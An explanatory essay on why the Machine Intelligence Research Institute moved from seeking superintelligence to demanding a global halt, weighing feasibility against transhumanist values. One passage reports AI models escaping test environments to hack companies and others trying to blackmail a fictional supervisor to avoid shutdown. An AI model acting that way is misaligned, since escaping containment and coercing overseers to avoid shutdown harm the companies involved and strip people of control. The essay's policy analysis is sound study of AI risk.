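# MIRI's 2023 call to halt AI and its transhumanist goals: was the earlier refusal about feasibility or values?

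## MIRI, transhumanism and the call for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger from artificial intelligence more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, together with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original purpose was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Since 2023 it has asked governments to stop anyone from building such AI. In the history on its website, MIRI now describes stopping AI development as "the only reasonable response" until researchers have learned to make it safe.

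In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that nobody could stop AI and that campaigning for a stop did harm. In 2023 MIRI called for a halt, yet he and his colleagues still hope for much of what he hoped for in 2001: longer lives, better minds and, one day, a superintelligence that serves human ends. The puzzle is how the same hopes could go with opposite policies.

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, was twenty when he co-founded the institute. He also started LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. He has chaired MIRI's board since 2023. When MIRI announced the appointment, it said his views already carried a large weight in its strategy. Soares became executive director in 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and president in 2023. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement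 Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he stopped paying into his pension because he thinks AI could end the human race within a decade. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, joined in 2012 after a master's degree in engineering, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Malo Bourgon*, and ran the institute's operations before taking that post in 2023. That November, Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) put MIRI's case to a US Senate forum on AI and "doomsday scenarios".

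Neither Soares nor Bourgon worked at the institute in 2001, so the change of mind is, strictly speaking, Yudkowsky's. MIRI made the 2023 demand as an organization, but its staff do not agree about everything. The board gives Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon separate research budgets because they favour different technical work. When MIRI (2024) published its new strategy, it included a dissent from its research manager, Lisa Thiergart, who wanted research to remain a substantial focus.

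### Transhumanism, superintelligence and alignment

Transhumanism is the hope that technology will carry people far beyond present limits of lifespan, health and intelligence. One example is whole-brain emulation, or uploading. If engineers could reproduce the workings of a brain on a computer in enough detail, the person might go on living there, and might think faster or better than before. Human enhancement is the wider term for raising human intelligence, whether by uploading or by biological means. MIRI developed among people with such hopes. Its first name included the word "Singularity", which refers to the point at which minds smarter than ours appear and transform the world. The Singularity Summit, an annual conference it helped organize, covered AI alongside brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine.

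A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. It would be as far ahead of people in science, engineering, strategy and persuasion as chess programs are in chess. MIRI's staff write in *The Problem*, an explainer for general readers, that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and that they would not feel comfortable ruling out its arrival in the next year or two. For transhumanists, superintelligence would be the most valuable invention of all, since it could do the research that their other hopes depend on. MIRI expects unprecedented prosperity if humanity gets through the transition safely.

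Whether it gets through depends on alignment, which means making an AI pursue what its makers or humanity would want. Yudkowsky's early name for this was Friendly AI; the word "alignment" came into use over a decade later. Small failures of alignment are already on record. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions AI models that broke out of their test environments and hacked real companies, and others that, in simulations, tried to blackmail a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down. MIRI fears the same kind of failure in a system too capable for anyone to switch off.

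Researchers disagree about how likely that is. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that a superintelligence built with present methods "would go catastrophically wrong". He also cited a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which, by his summary, the median AI researcher saw about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. MIRI is much more pessimistic. In an update on its work, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspend the most advanced research. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks such fears are overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what everyone reads.

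### Pause, halt and relinquishment

Proposals to stop a technology differ in how the stop is supposed to end.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear time frame.

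A halt ends when stated conditions hold, however long that takes. MIRI, for example, demands an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such an agreement, which would last until development can go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky had earlier contrasted a halt with a pause in the title of his TIME article answering the open letter, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

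Relinquishment means giving up a technology so that no one ever develops it. The word came into common use in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* that humanity should give up certain lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because the knowledge itself was too dangerous to pursue.

"Pacing", a newer term, is a weaker demand than any of these. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted these tools to exist but were not yet asking anyone to use them.

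These differences affect how sharp Yudkowsky's reversal was. In 2001 he argued against relinquishment, and since 2023 he has asked for a halt. A person could consistently reject relinquishment and support a halt. But Yudkowsky had also called stopping AI impossible, and that objection, if sound, would count against a halt as well.

### What the institute was trying to do, 2000–2026

Most of these dates come from MIRI's own accounts of its history.

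- 2000: Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute to accelerate progress toward smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that a greater intelligence would also be a more moral one.
- 2001–2003: The aim became Friendly AI, a system with good goals that its makers had deliberately given it. Yudkowsky published a long technical treatment, *Creating Friendly AI*, in 2001, though MIRI puts its own change of focus at around 2003.
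- 2006–2012: The institute tried to create a community that took these problems seriously, through the Singularity Summit and through the essays by Yudkowsky that gave rise to LessWrong. He still expected the institute, or a group much like it, to build the first Friendly AI.
- 2013: It took its present name, cut back on public outreach and turned to the mathematics of Friendly AI.
- About 2014–2015: The target became smaller. In place of an AI that would look after the whole future, Yudkowsky came to favour a limited one, aligned well enough to carry out a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The stock illustration, which was not his actual plan, is an AI that destroys the world's advanced computer chips. The dating is approximate and rests on later reconstruction.
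- 2017: MIRI added a new set of engineering-heavy research projects, still in search of a way to align a smarter-than-human system.
- 2020–2022: It regrouped, scaling back its alignment research from late 2020 and looking for other plans. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that the new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke.
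- 2023: It began to seek a halt. Yudkowsky's article in TIME appeared in March, and during the year MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research.
- 2024: MIRI (2024), setting out its communications strategy, gave its objective as persuading the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. It also started a program on the technical side of AI governance.
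- 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September. In November the MIRI Technical Governance Team released the draft agreement, which would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research.
- 2026: MIRI went on seeking a halt and tried to reach more people. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. By November MIRI had also published a statement by Scher that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on its behalf.

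For more than twenty years, the institute went from one plan to another without making a halt its objective. Until the regrouping, it assumed that somebody would build smarter-than-human AI fairly soon, and it worked to hurry that AI, make it friendly, or finish a safe version first. Yudkowsky stated the choice not to seek a halt in his 2001 text, and the institute kept to it for two decades, so an explanation of the refusal has to cover that whole period as well as the text.

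The institute's position in 2001 is also hard to compare directly with its position in 2023, because in 2001 it was partway between its first aim and its next one. Yudkowsky was already writing about how to give an AI good goals, but the organization had not yet made that its main work. His view of the danger was changing during the same years that he wrote that no one could stop the technology.

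### The question

MIRI has reversed its policy but says its goals have not changed. In a footnote to the strategy update that announced its demand for a halt, MIRI says it would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. If its goals stayed the same, did judgments of feasibility rather than values drive its earlier refusal?

A policy depends on what a person wants and what they think can be done. If MIRI's transhumanist goals have stayed the same, its 2023 call for a halt therefore suggests that its earlier refusal was about feasibility. There are three reasons to be cautious about this inference.

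"What can be done" covers two separate judgments. One is how likely governments are to agree on a halt, enforce it and keep it long enough to matter. The other is how likely researchers are to solve alignment before someone builds a superintelligence. A person who lost faith in alignment might turn to a halt without thinking it had become any more feasible.

People's values can also change while their goals stay the same, if they come to weigh delay differently. Two people may both want a transhuman future but disagree about how much of its value is lost if it arrives later. Deaths from aging are the usual example. If a technology would end these deaths, each year of delay loses all the lives it would have saved that year. Someone who gives great weight to that loss will need to see a much greater danger before accepting a halt than someone who thinks mainly about the very long run.

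Feasibility and values are not fully independent explanations, since people tend to find reasons why something they don't want is impossible. Yudkowsky may have sincerely believed in 2001 that a halt was impossible, partly because he wanted the technology so much. If so, his stated reason was what he actually thought, but it doesn't fully explain why he thought it.

The answer matters because it helps show whether other people with these goals will support restraint once it looks possible. Many people who build or fund advanced AI hope for the same future as MIRI. The 1,224 employees opened their letter by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", then said that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set its pace. Verification methods, draft treaties and signs of interest from rival governments should win some of these people over if they hold back because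 they doubt a halt is workable, but will change little if their goals are the obstacle. Some people do object because of their goals. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause now would probably mean it is never developed. MIRI's leaders agree that never building it would be a tragedy, but they still call for a halt.

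There are three proposed explanations for the earlier refusal. The first is that a halt looked impossible, so asking for one seemed a waste of effort or worse. The second is that transhumanist goals ruled it out, because people who expected superintelligence to end disease and death were unwilling to hold it back. The third is that a halt seemed unnecessary because people hoped alignment research would produce a safe superintelligence, or a limited AI able to perform a pivotal act, and either would remove the danger.

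## What MIRI asks for and what it still hopes for

If MIRI had given up its transhumanist goals, that would largely explain its change of policy. The change is puzzling only if MIRI still holds those goals, and the main evidence so far that it does is its own assurance. MIRI's demand on governments is severe enough to justify a closer look at that assurance.

### The demand

Yudkowsky first called for a halt in an article that TIME published on 29 March 2023. He had declined to sign the open letter asking for a six-month pause because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that six months would be better than nothing, but that nobody had a plan for survival that needed only six more months.

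He asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computing jobs that produce new AI models. Governments would shut down the big clusters of specialised chips that companies use for this, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. The cap would fall over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Militaries would have to obey it too. He could imagine one exemption, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology and kept too weak to talk or plan, but he would drop even that if it complicated matters.

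If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, Yudkowsky wanted the others to be ready to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Two days later, either because people had read this as a call for nuclear strikes or because he expected them to, he clarified that he meant the risk of retaliation by the other side, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He did not think every country had to sign, and wrote that the plan would be impossible if they all had to. His precedent for striking a non-signatory was Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. This is a weak precedent because, as a commenter pointed out, no treaty authorised that raid. In another addendum, he defended his bluntness by arguing that laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that anyone who calls for one should be honest about that.

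Yudkowsky did not expect governments to do any of this when he asked for a halt. He called it a last resort, and wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options because he doubted that this one existed. When a LessWrong reader later described the article as a milestone in MIRI's strategy, Yudkowsky replied that he was still no great optimist about policy: "There is just nothing else left."

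In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it wants the major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until two conditions are met. Humanity's understanding, and its justified confidence in that understanding, must have "drastically changed", and the systems must be secure enough that malicious or careless people can't get hold of them. The second condition would matter even if researchers had solved alignment, because an AI that does exactly what a malicious or careless owner wants is still dangerous. MIRI asks governments that aren't ready for a halt to at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical controls they would need to stop AI development later.

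MIRI's communications strategy of May 2024 stated its objective under the heading "Shut it Down". Gretta Duleba, its communications manager at the time, wrote that ordinary political bargaining would weaken any shutdown law into an ineffective compromise. She thought politicians would act strongly enough only if they came to believe that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, but she answered that other organizations were already doing that and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI.

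None of these texts gives an end date. Harlan Stewart, who joined MIRI's communications team around the time of the change, wrote of putting the brakes on AI "for a very long time", until the world finds some realistic path forward. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the field had taken more than sixty years to reach the AI of 2023, and that making superintelligence safe could reasonably take at least half as long, which is thirty years or more. This helps explain why he saw so little use in a six-month pause.

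### What MIRI says it still wants

The TIME article contains few traces of transhumanism. Yudkowsky conceded that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given precision, preparation and new scientific insights, but he didn't say he hoped anyone would do it. The article doesn't mention uploading or longer lives, and its exemption for biology is at most a hint of what he would like AI to be used for.

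MIRI says more about its hopes in its strategy documents, though mostly in footnotes. In one footnote, it writes that never developing superintelligence would be "an enormous tragedy" and cites a 2022 essay by Soares, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, whose title is a fair summary of the position. Soares wants human values to mature rather than stay frozen as they are now, and he hopes that people will one day explore the galaxies alongside artificial minds with desires of their own. He fears that a carelessly built superintelligence would prevent all of this. On this view, both a permanent ban and a reckless launch would lose the amazing future, but the launch would also kill everyone alive.

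Duleba added a similar note to "Shut it Down". She wrote that MIRI remains committed to the idea that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic and would waste a great deal of potential. MIRI wants humanity to build them once people know how to do so safely.

There is some reason to discount these statements. A footnote is easy to write, and MIRI had a reason to reassure the readers of its strategy posts, since many of them share its old hopes and some give it money (in the communications strategy, Duleba mentioned a fundraiser planned for later that year). On the other hand, MIRI was trying to persuade politicians to shut down an industry, and admitting that it would eventually like superintelligence does nothing to help with that. An organization that cared only about winning the campaign would probably have left the admission out. Given the dates, Soares's essay seems to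 be better evidence.

 He published it in 2022, before MIRI had a campaign to protect or a reversal to justify.

In both the strategy update and the communications strategy, MIRI says in its own name that permanently losing superintelligence would be a tragedy. It attributes a more specific belief only to Soares, its president, and Yudkowsky, its chair. They think that people as intelligent as today's "should not be attempting technical alignment" at all, and that humanity should first use enhancement, for example uploading, to produce smarter people who can work out alignment. Other staff have more hope for ordinary researchers, and in the strategy update MIRI promised to keep investing in alignment research.

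### Whether the goals were abandoned

MIRI began as an institute to hasten superintelligence, and it now wants to shut down the laboratories closest to building it. A disappointed ally could easily conclude that MIRI has dropped its old goals.

This is wrong about what MIRI ultimately wants, unless the footnotes and Soares's essay are insincere, but it is closer to the truth about what MIRI does. Neither strategy document from 2024 contains a program of work on uploading, life extension or human enhancement. They describe policy, communications and AI research. They mention enhancement as something humanity ought to pursue, but MIRI leaves that work to others.

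After the TIME article, a critic with transhumanist hopes objected in the LessWrong discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that restrictions would delay life extension by years or decades. He was sympathetic to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible, and he put the risk of ruin at about 1%. He would accept restrictions only in return for a "bribe" of vastly more money for life extension research and for ways of raising human intelligence without AI. Another commenter replied that virtually everyone working on alignment would favour that funding and already did, though this was only one person's impression of the community. The two agreed that longer lives and better minds were worth funding, but disagreed about how large the risk was and how much harm waiting would do.

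A more serious version of the charge is that MIRI's stated hope for eventual superintelligence has no practical effect if no one can ever meet its conditions. Whether anyone can depends on the route out of the halt that Soares and Yudkowsky propose.

### From a halt to superintelligence

Under a halt, regulators would have to decide when it was safe to resume AI development, which MIRI concedes may be hard. Nobody knows what test would show that an AI smarter than the people testing it is safe. Soares therefore suggested that researchers stop trying to build general AI from scratch and work on brain emulation or cognitive enhancement instead. MIRI considers the risks of that work far lower and the criteria for success much clearer. For example, friends of someone whose brain had been emulated could talk to the emulation and judge whether it was still the person they knew, and examiners could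 test an enhanced mathematician on hard problems.

In the plan, the halt comes first because the later work takes time. To succeed, it must keep anyone from building a superintelligence until that work is finished.

The next step is enhancement. The most modest of the suggested methods is embryo selection, in which a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, reads their DNA, and implants the one with the highest predicted intelligence. A commenter in the discussion of the TIME article thought that parents could already do this and that it might gain them a couple of IQ points, which is far less than the plan needs.

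Gene editing might provide it. The fullest case for this comes from the comments on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong summary of an interview with Yudkowsky. A commenter whose company works on making many edits at once claimed that existing data would almost certainly allow someone to produce a person with an IQ in the high 100s or low 200s (the average is 100). He thought the technique was perhaps five to eight years away. He said the main obstacle was finding a reliable way to turn an edited stem cell into an embryo, and that a promising project had stalled for lack of $4 million to test it in primates. These are an enthusiast's estimates, made in a comment thread by someone with a commercial interest in the field.

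Some of his other numbers are more doubtful. He first said that the human gene pool contains enough variation for a predicted IQ of around 1700. He got this figure by adding up the small effects of some 20,000 genetic variants, and pointed to chickens, which breeders have made 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. A sceptic asked why intelligence should behave like a chicken's weight and not like running speed, which has mechanical limits. He then conceded that an IQ of 1700 might not mean anything, and that even 300 would probably require changes to other parts of human nature.

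Uploading looks further away. The same commenter noted that scientists had only recently mapped the neurons of a fruit fly and still could not reproduce what its brain does. Others hope for brain implants. One objection is that anyone who could connect neurons to silicon that thinks usefully would be close to building a superintelligence from the silicon alone.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares set the target for human enhancement one or two steps beyond researchers like Einstein or John von Neumann. They think enhancement on this scale is possible, and say they have talked to people in biotechnology about it. Yudkowsky also discussed the subject with Daniel Faggella in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an interview for Faggella's series The Trajectory.

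The extra intelligence is supposed to improve researchers' judgment more than their speed. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, a forum post, quotes a guess by Yudkowsky that unenhanced researchers given a hundred years would settle on "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone. In most fields, people notice when a theory fails and find a better one. He expects no second attempt with superintelligence, so researchers have to know beforehand whether their idea will work. People are bad at this because they rationalise and grow fond of their own ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine augmented people who catch themselves doing so, until "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed". They would still make mistakes, but they would no longer be systematically overconfident in fields that are new to them.

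This gives a rough test of whether the enhancement has worked. Augmented researchers could make predictions about hard, unfamiliar problems that are not lethal, and others could track how often they were right. A long record of correct predictions would be some reason to trust them on alignment, although alignment may differ from every problem in that record.

After that they would have to solve it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how long this would take, and it is hard to see how they could. The stopping point is MIRI's first condition, justified confidence in the relevant science. Officials who could not judge the safety of an AI would probably be unable to follow the enhanced researchers' proof either, so they would have to decide whether to trust the researchers. That would probably be easier than judging an AI, because people have long experience of judging other people, but the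 officials would still understand the matter less than the researchers do.

People would build a superintelligence only after that, and only if MIRI's second condition held and the system was safe from theft and misuse. There might be less hurry by then. MIRI thinks emulation or enhancement could bring many of the near-term benefits people hope to get from aligned AI, including help in reducing other extinction risks.

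If gene editing does take five to eight years, the children would need another twenty to twenty-five to grow up and train, so their work on alignment could not start in earnest for roughly twenty-five to thirty-three years. That is about as long as the halt Yudkowsky suggested in TIME, and it doesn't include the time needed to solve the problem. A method that worked on adults would shorten the wait considerably.

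### Whether the route would work

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has raised the objection that more geniuses would speed up dangerous AI as much as alignment. Intelligence is useful for both, and far more people now work on making AI capable than on making it safe. If enhanced people chose their careers as clever people do now, most of those who went into AI would be making it more capable.

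The halt is meant to come first, which answers this objection for as long as the halt lasts. With large training runs forbidden, an enhanced engineer could not simply join a laboratory and improve the next model. But enhancement would also make the halt harder to maintain. Yudkowsky wanted the cap on computing power to fall as algorithms improved. People cleverer than von Neumann could presumably improve algorithms very quickly, even on paper, until a dangerous AI needed no more hardware than a small group could hide. One participant in the discussion of the Trajectory interview took this point to an extreme, saying that a person with an IQ of 1700 could program a superintelligence alone.

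A second reply seems weaker to me. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that enhancement would cure overconfidence, enhanced people would see the danger more clearly and fewer of them would want to build the AI.

The world's cleverest AI researchers already disagree about the risk, and a person can reason well about a danger and still risk other people's lives for money or fame. So although Byrnes's objection does not rule out the route, it does mean that the halt must come first. The objection counts more heavily against proposals to start enhancing people before a halt. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, for instance, favours enhancing people so that they can work on AI policy and a pause, which would leave other enhanced people free to work on AI in the meantime.

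Another objection is that genetic methods are too slow. A participant in the discussion of the interview accepted that dramatic enhancement was possible, but could barely see a route to a ban and saw none to a ban thorough enough to stop reckless groups from building general AI within ten or twenty years. The advocate of gene editing largely agreed, saying that gene editing would probably not help without some kind of pause. But he argued that it would not take many generations, since a single one could include people smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He was also working on methods for adults, because he doubted there would be time for children to grow up.

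This exchange would not much trouble Yudkowsky and Soares. They propose enhancement as a use for the time a halt would provide, not as a way to win a race against the AI companies, so thirty years is acceptable if the halt lasts forty. But the plan then depends on a halt happening and lasting long enough, and Yudkowsky himself did not expect one.

Enhanced researchers might still not be clever enough to design a safe AI. One commenter asked why someone with an IQ of 200 should be able to control an AI at 400, when a person at 80 could not control one at 200. The reply was that nobody would have to control it, because the enhanced researchers would design an AI that wanted the right things from the start. That answers his question correctly, but it gives no reason to think that an IQ of 200 is enough to design such an AI. Even Yudkowsky and Soares write only that people at their target level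 "might" begin to see and correct their own flaws.

A more radical criticism is that a long halt would teach people nothing. In the discussion of the TIME article, a commenter argued that engineers learn from the failures of things they build, so people who are barred from building large AI systems will not discover how they go wrong, even after thirty years. His opponent answered that governments also need time to work out rules, testing and monitoring, and then to spread good practice from one country to the rest. When asked for an example of good government or good engineering that had developed without feedback from failure, the opponent admitted that he had none.

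Enhancement allows feedback, an advantage that neither of them mentioned. If an edit harms someone, or does less than expected from the data, doctors can see this and change the method for the next person. Such a failure could be terrible for that person, which is an ethical problem too, but it would not end the human race. Doctors would have had many attempts to improve enhancement before the enhanced researchers faced a problem that allows only one.

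### What enhanced people would want

In TIME, Yudkowsky attacked OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do the "alignment homework". His own plan also leaves that work to minds smarter than ours, but they would be enhanced humans. An AI has whatever values its training happened to produce, and it is uncertain whether anyone can make those the right ones. An enhanced person would start with a human brain and upbringing, and would presumably care about roughly what other people care about.

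That may not be enough. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, another forum post, considers what could go wrong in people who can alter their own minds. One case is a patient who found that an electrode in her brain stimulated an erotic circuit, and pressed its button until she was neglecting all her obligations. Most such traps are less worrying, the post argues, because they cripple whoever falls into them, and a person who does nothing but press a button will not take over the world. Changes that leave a person fully capable are more alarming. Genes already incline most people to feel less empathy for outsiders, and someone could become far more intelligent without losing that trait.

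The obvious precaution would be to select for kindness along with intelligence. The gene-editing advocate thought this possible to a degree, and suggested reducing the upper end of sociopathic tendencies. But he said the genes behind personality interact in complicated ways, so researchers would need much larger samples to find the right ones. He also expected smarter people to be better at manipulating others. Another participant worried about the mental health of enhanced people. Having experienced psychosis himself, he thought greater analytic ability could make delusions far more terrifying. The advocate replied that mental illness generally becomes less common as IQ rises, though this is little evidence about minds beyond the present range.

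Uploads are a harder case than edited children. A child takes two decades to grow up, which gives society time to notice if something is wrong. An upload could make a million copies of itself in a few hours, and might then speed itself up or rewrite itself. The sooner a method of enhancement would make it possible to end a halt, the more it resembles the technology the halt is meant to stop.

Some people who accept the need for caution doubt that anyone has to take these risks. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update argued that unenhanced researchers might solve alignment within ten years. By his count, only ten to twenty people had tried original lines of attack, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Such a field can look hopeless until someone asks a different question. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled, until Einstein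 showed that they didn't need it. Another commenter, discussing the Trajectory interview, suggested that if overoptimism is the main problem, a research organization devoted to getting things right the first time might correct much of it without changing anyone's brain.

Yudkowsky answers both of them with his guess about the hundred years. If that guess is wrong, a halt could end in more than one way. MIRI's stated conditions would allow for this, because they require knowledge and security but do not specify who has to do the research.

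### When a halt becomes relinquishment

If nobody ever meets the conditions for lifting the halt, it would have the same result as relinquishment. The halt would still be officially temporary, but there would be no superintelligence. How likely this is depends on whose beliefs one starts from. For staff who think that ordinary researchers might succeed, enhancement is one of several ways the halt could end. Yudkowsky expects ordinary researchers to fail even with a century to work, so for him ending the halt depends almost entirely on enhancement. If that failed too, his halt would be relinquishment in practice, although he has hoped for a good superintelligence longer than anyone else at MIRI.

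Enhancement is speculative but has some basis. Embryo selection exists, the obstacles to gene editing are technical ones that laboratories can work on, and von Neumann shows that a human brain can be much better than most. But a gain of a couple of IQ points is very far from producing someone beyond von Neumann, and no one has made significant progress toward that.

Politics may be the greater obstacle. MIRI is trying to convince governments and the public that superintelligence would kill them and their children, while it mentions its hope for a good superintelligence in footnotes. If the campaign succeeds, the people who decide when to end the halt will have heard the warning many times but hardly anything about that hope. Most of them will not be transhumanists. They may see no reason to consider ending the halt, however good the enhanced researchers' work is, and they may not want researchers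 to be enhanced at all.

A very long halt has its own dangers. One participant in the discussion of the Trajectory interview feared that over several generations more of the world would fall under regimes like North Korea's, which modern surveillance could make impossible to overthrow. The gene-editing advocate replied that the world had been growing more democratic and prosperous. He also thought that aligned AI would lead to a global dictatorship by default, because its makers have every incentive to align it with themselves. Neither had much evidence about a future so far off, but anyone who wants a halt to last until a generation of geniuses has grown up needs some view of how governments would change in the meantime.

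A halt that turned into relinquishment would not prove that MIRI had changed its goals. Its leaders believe that building superintelligence with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone with that belief can prefer a safe superintelligence to none, and none to an unsafe one, and so can campaign for a halt knowing that it might never end. Never building superintelligence would be a tragedy by MIRI's own account, but people would survive and could still try something else.

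This ranking doesn't account for time, and neither do MIRI's statements about its hopes. The tragedy its footnotes describe is *never* building a superintelligence. The TIME article and the two strategy documents don't discuss what people lose if it comes thirty or a hundred years late, when nearly everyone now alive will have died. Some transhumanists consider this the greatest loss of all. A participant in the discussion of the TIME article pointed out that anyone who cares mainly about people now living, and who believes that only superintelligence can stop aging, would have to regard a thirty-year ban as mass manslaughter. MIRI's texts show that it still wants the same future as before, but not how much it minds the wait or whether Yudkowsky minded it more in 2001.

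## The view that a halt was rejected because it looked impossible

MIRI's leaders say they still want the future that Yudkowsky wanted in 2001, but they have reversed his policy. The simplest explanation is that he used to think a halt was impossible. This is also the explanation he gave at the time, and he went on giving versions of it for years. The inference from the reversal to this explanation has three premises and a conclusion:

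1. Yudkowsky's goals stayed the same between 2001 and 2023.
2. His policy reversed: he refused to seek a halt in 2001 and asked for one in 2023.
3. What changed in between was his judgment of what could be done.
4. So that judgment, and not his goals, drove the earlier refusal.

The policy reversal is the easiest premise to establish. In 2001 Yudkowsky saw no way to keep everyone from developing AI. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, he and Soares treat this as an enforcement problem. Governments would have to make sure that nobody used AI chips to develop more capable AIs, and better ways of checking would let them permit more of the ordinary uses.

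Those who think transhumanist goals ruled out a halt dispute the argument's first premise, since Yudkowsky may have minded delay far more in 2001 than in 2023. Those who explain the 2023 call by the failure of alignment research accept the third premise only if it refers to alignment rather than a halt. Yudkowsky's doubts in TIME about whether a halt was possible support them. If his goals influenced what he thought possible, the conclusion does not follow even from true premises.

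The reversal shows only that Yudkowsky's goals did not rule out a halt in all circumstances. They may still have contributed to his earlier refusal. Suppose a man who dislikes flying and can't afford a ticket flies once he has the money. His dislike wasn't enough to keep him at home, but it may be why he never looked for a cheaper ticket. The inference that Yudkowsky refused because a halt looked impossible therefore needs support from the reasons he gave at the time.

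### Bill Joy's "we"

Yudkowsky gave those reasons in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* (chapter 6). He already thought AI could be dangerous when he wrote it. He took the term "existential risk" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for anything that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom had ranked the sudden disasters of this kind by probability, and Yudkowsky noted that badly programmed superintelligence came fourth out of eleven.

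Yudkowsky's case against relinquishment starts from a difference between AI and technologies such as cloning. Opponents of cloning succeed if it stays rare, and he thought a strong enough backlash might confine it to a secretive and expensive business in a few poor countries. He called AI and nanotechnology (the building of machines from individual molecules) "catalytic", apparently meaning that a single success would transform everything else. Opponents of a catalytic technology succeed only if nobody ever develops it, so a ban on AI that 99% of the world obeyed would still fail.

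Joy had written that "we" must give up these technologies. Yudkowsky replied that humanity lacks the unity that the word implies. If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could much more easily end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy. He granted that the United States and most other nations might adopt a policy against AI. His main doubt was therefore whether an agreement among most governments could restrain everyone else, and for how long.

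Yudkowsky thought a halt would fail because computers keep getting cheaper. In March 2001 he put the power of a single chip at about a billion operations per second, doubling every couple of years, and he thought the combined power of the world's networked computers was growing much faster. Nobody knew how much computing power an AI would need, but he argued that more of it would let less brilliant researchers succeed. He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line far above human level, slowly sinking toward a row of peaks that represent the best AI projects. Someone has built an AI when the line touches the highest peak.

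He thought a ban would stop law-abiding researchers, but AI would keep getting easier to build. It would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of factions that ignored it, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement". Eventually, given a global network with a million times the power of a human brain, people might create an AI by accident.

To prevent this, governments would have to stop progress in computing itself. Yudkowsky would not believe that anyone could do that until they had managed the easier task of getting the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. Nearly everyone has a use for computers, so persuading the world to give up better ones should be harder.

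This is a reasonable test of relinquishment, but a halt doesn't have to pass it. Abolishing nuclear weapons requires governments to give up something they already have and rely on, while halting AI requires them to refrain from building something that does not yet exist. Governments have done much better at keeping new countries from getting the bomb than at disarming the countries that have it. Yudkowsky could answer that even their record with new countries is not good enough, since on his view a single failure is fatal.

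The argument about cheap computers is also weaker against a halt, because a halt can be temporary and the chapter gives no dates for the country, the faction or the hacker. If the hacker were fifty years away, a thirty-year halt could still succeed. The hacker also looks less threatening now that the most capable AI comes from huge clusters of chips, but Yudkowsky could not have known that in 2001.

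### The harm of a failed ban

Yudkowsky argued against campaigning for a halt at all because he thought the cause would do damage. Many impossible causes are harmless, and people who think them hopeless just ignore them.

He thought that if campaigners won over the public but failed to change the law, they would spread the idea that AI is evil, which would make AI less safe. People who see AIs as enemies concentrate on restraining them, but he believed that an AI has no natural desire to dominate anyone, so its makers should concentrate on giving it good goals. He also expected the public to condemn Friendly AI along with every other AI project, while progress in computing continued almost as before.

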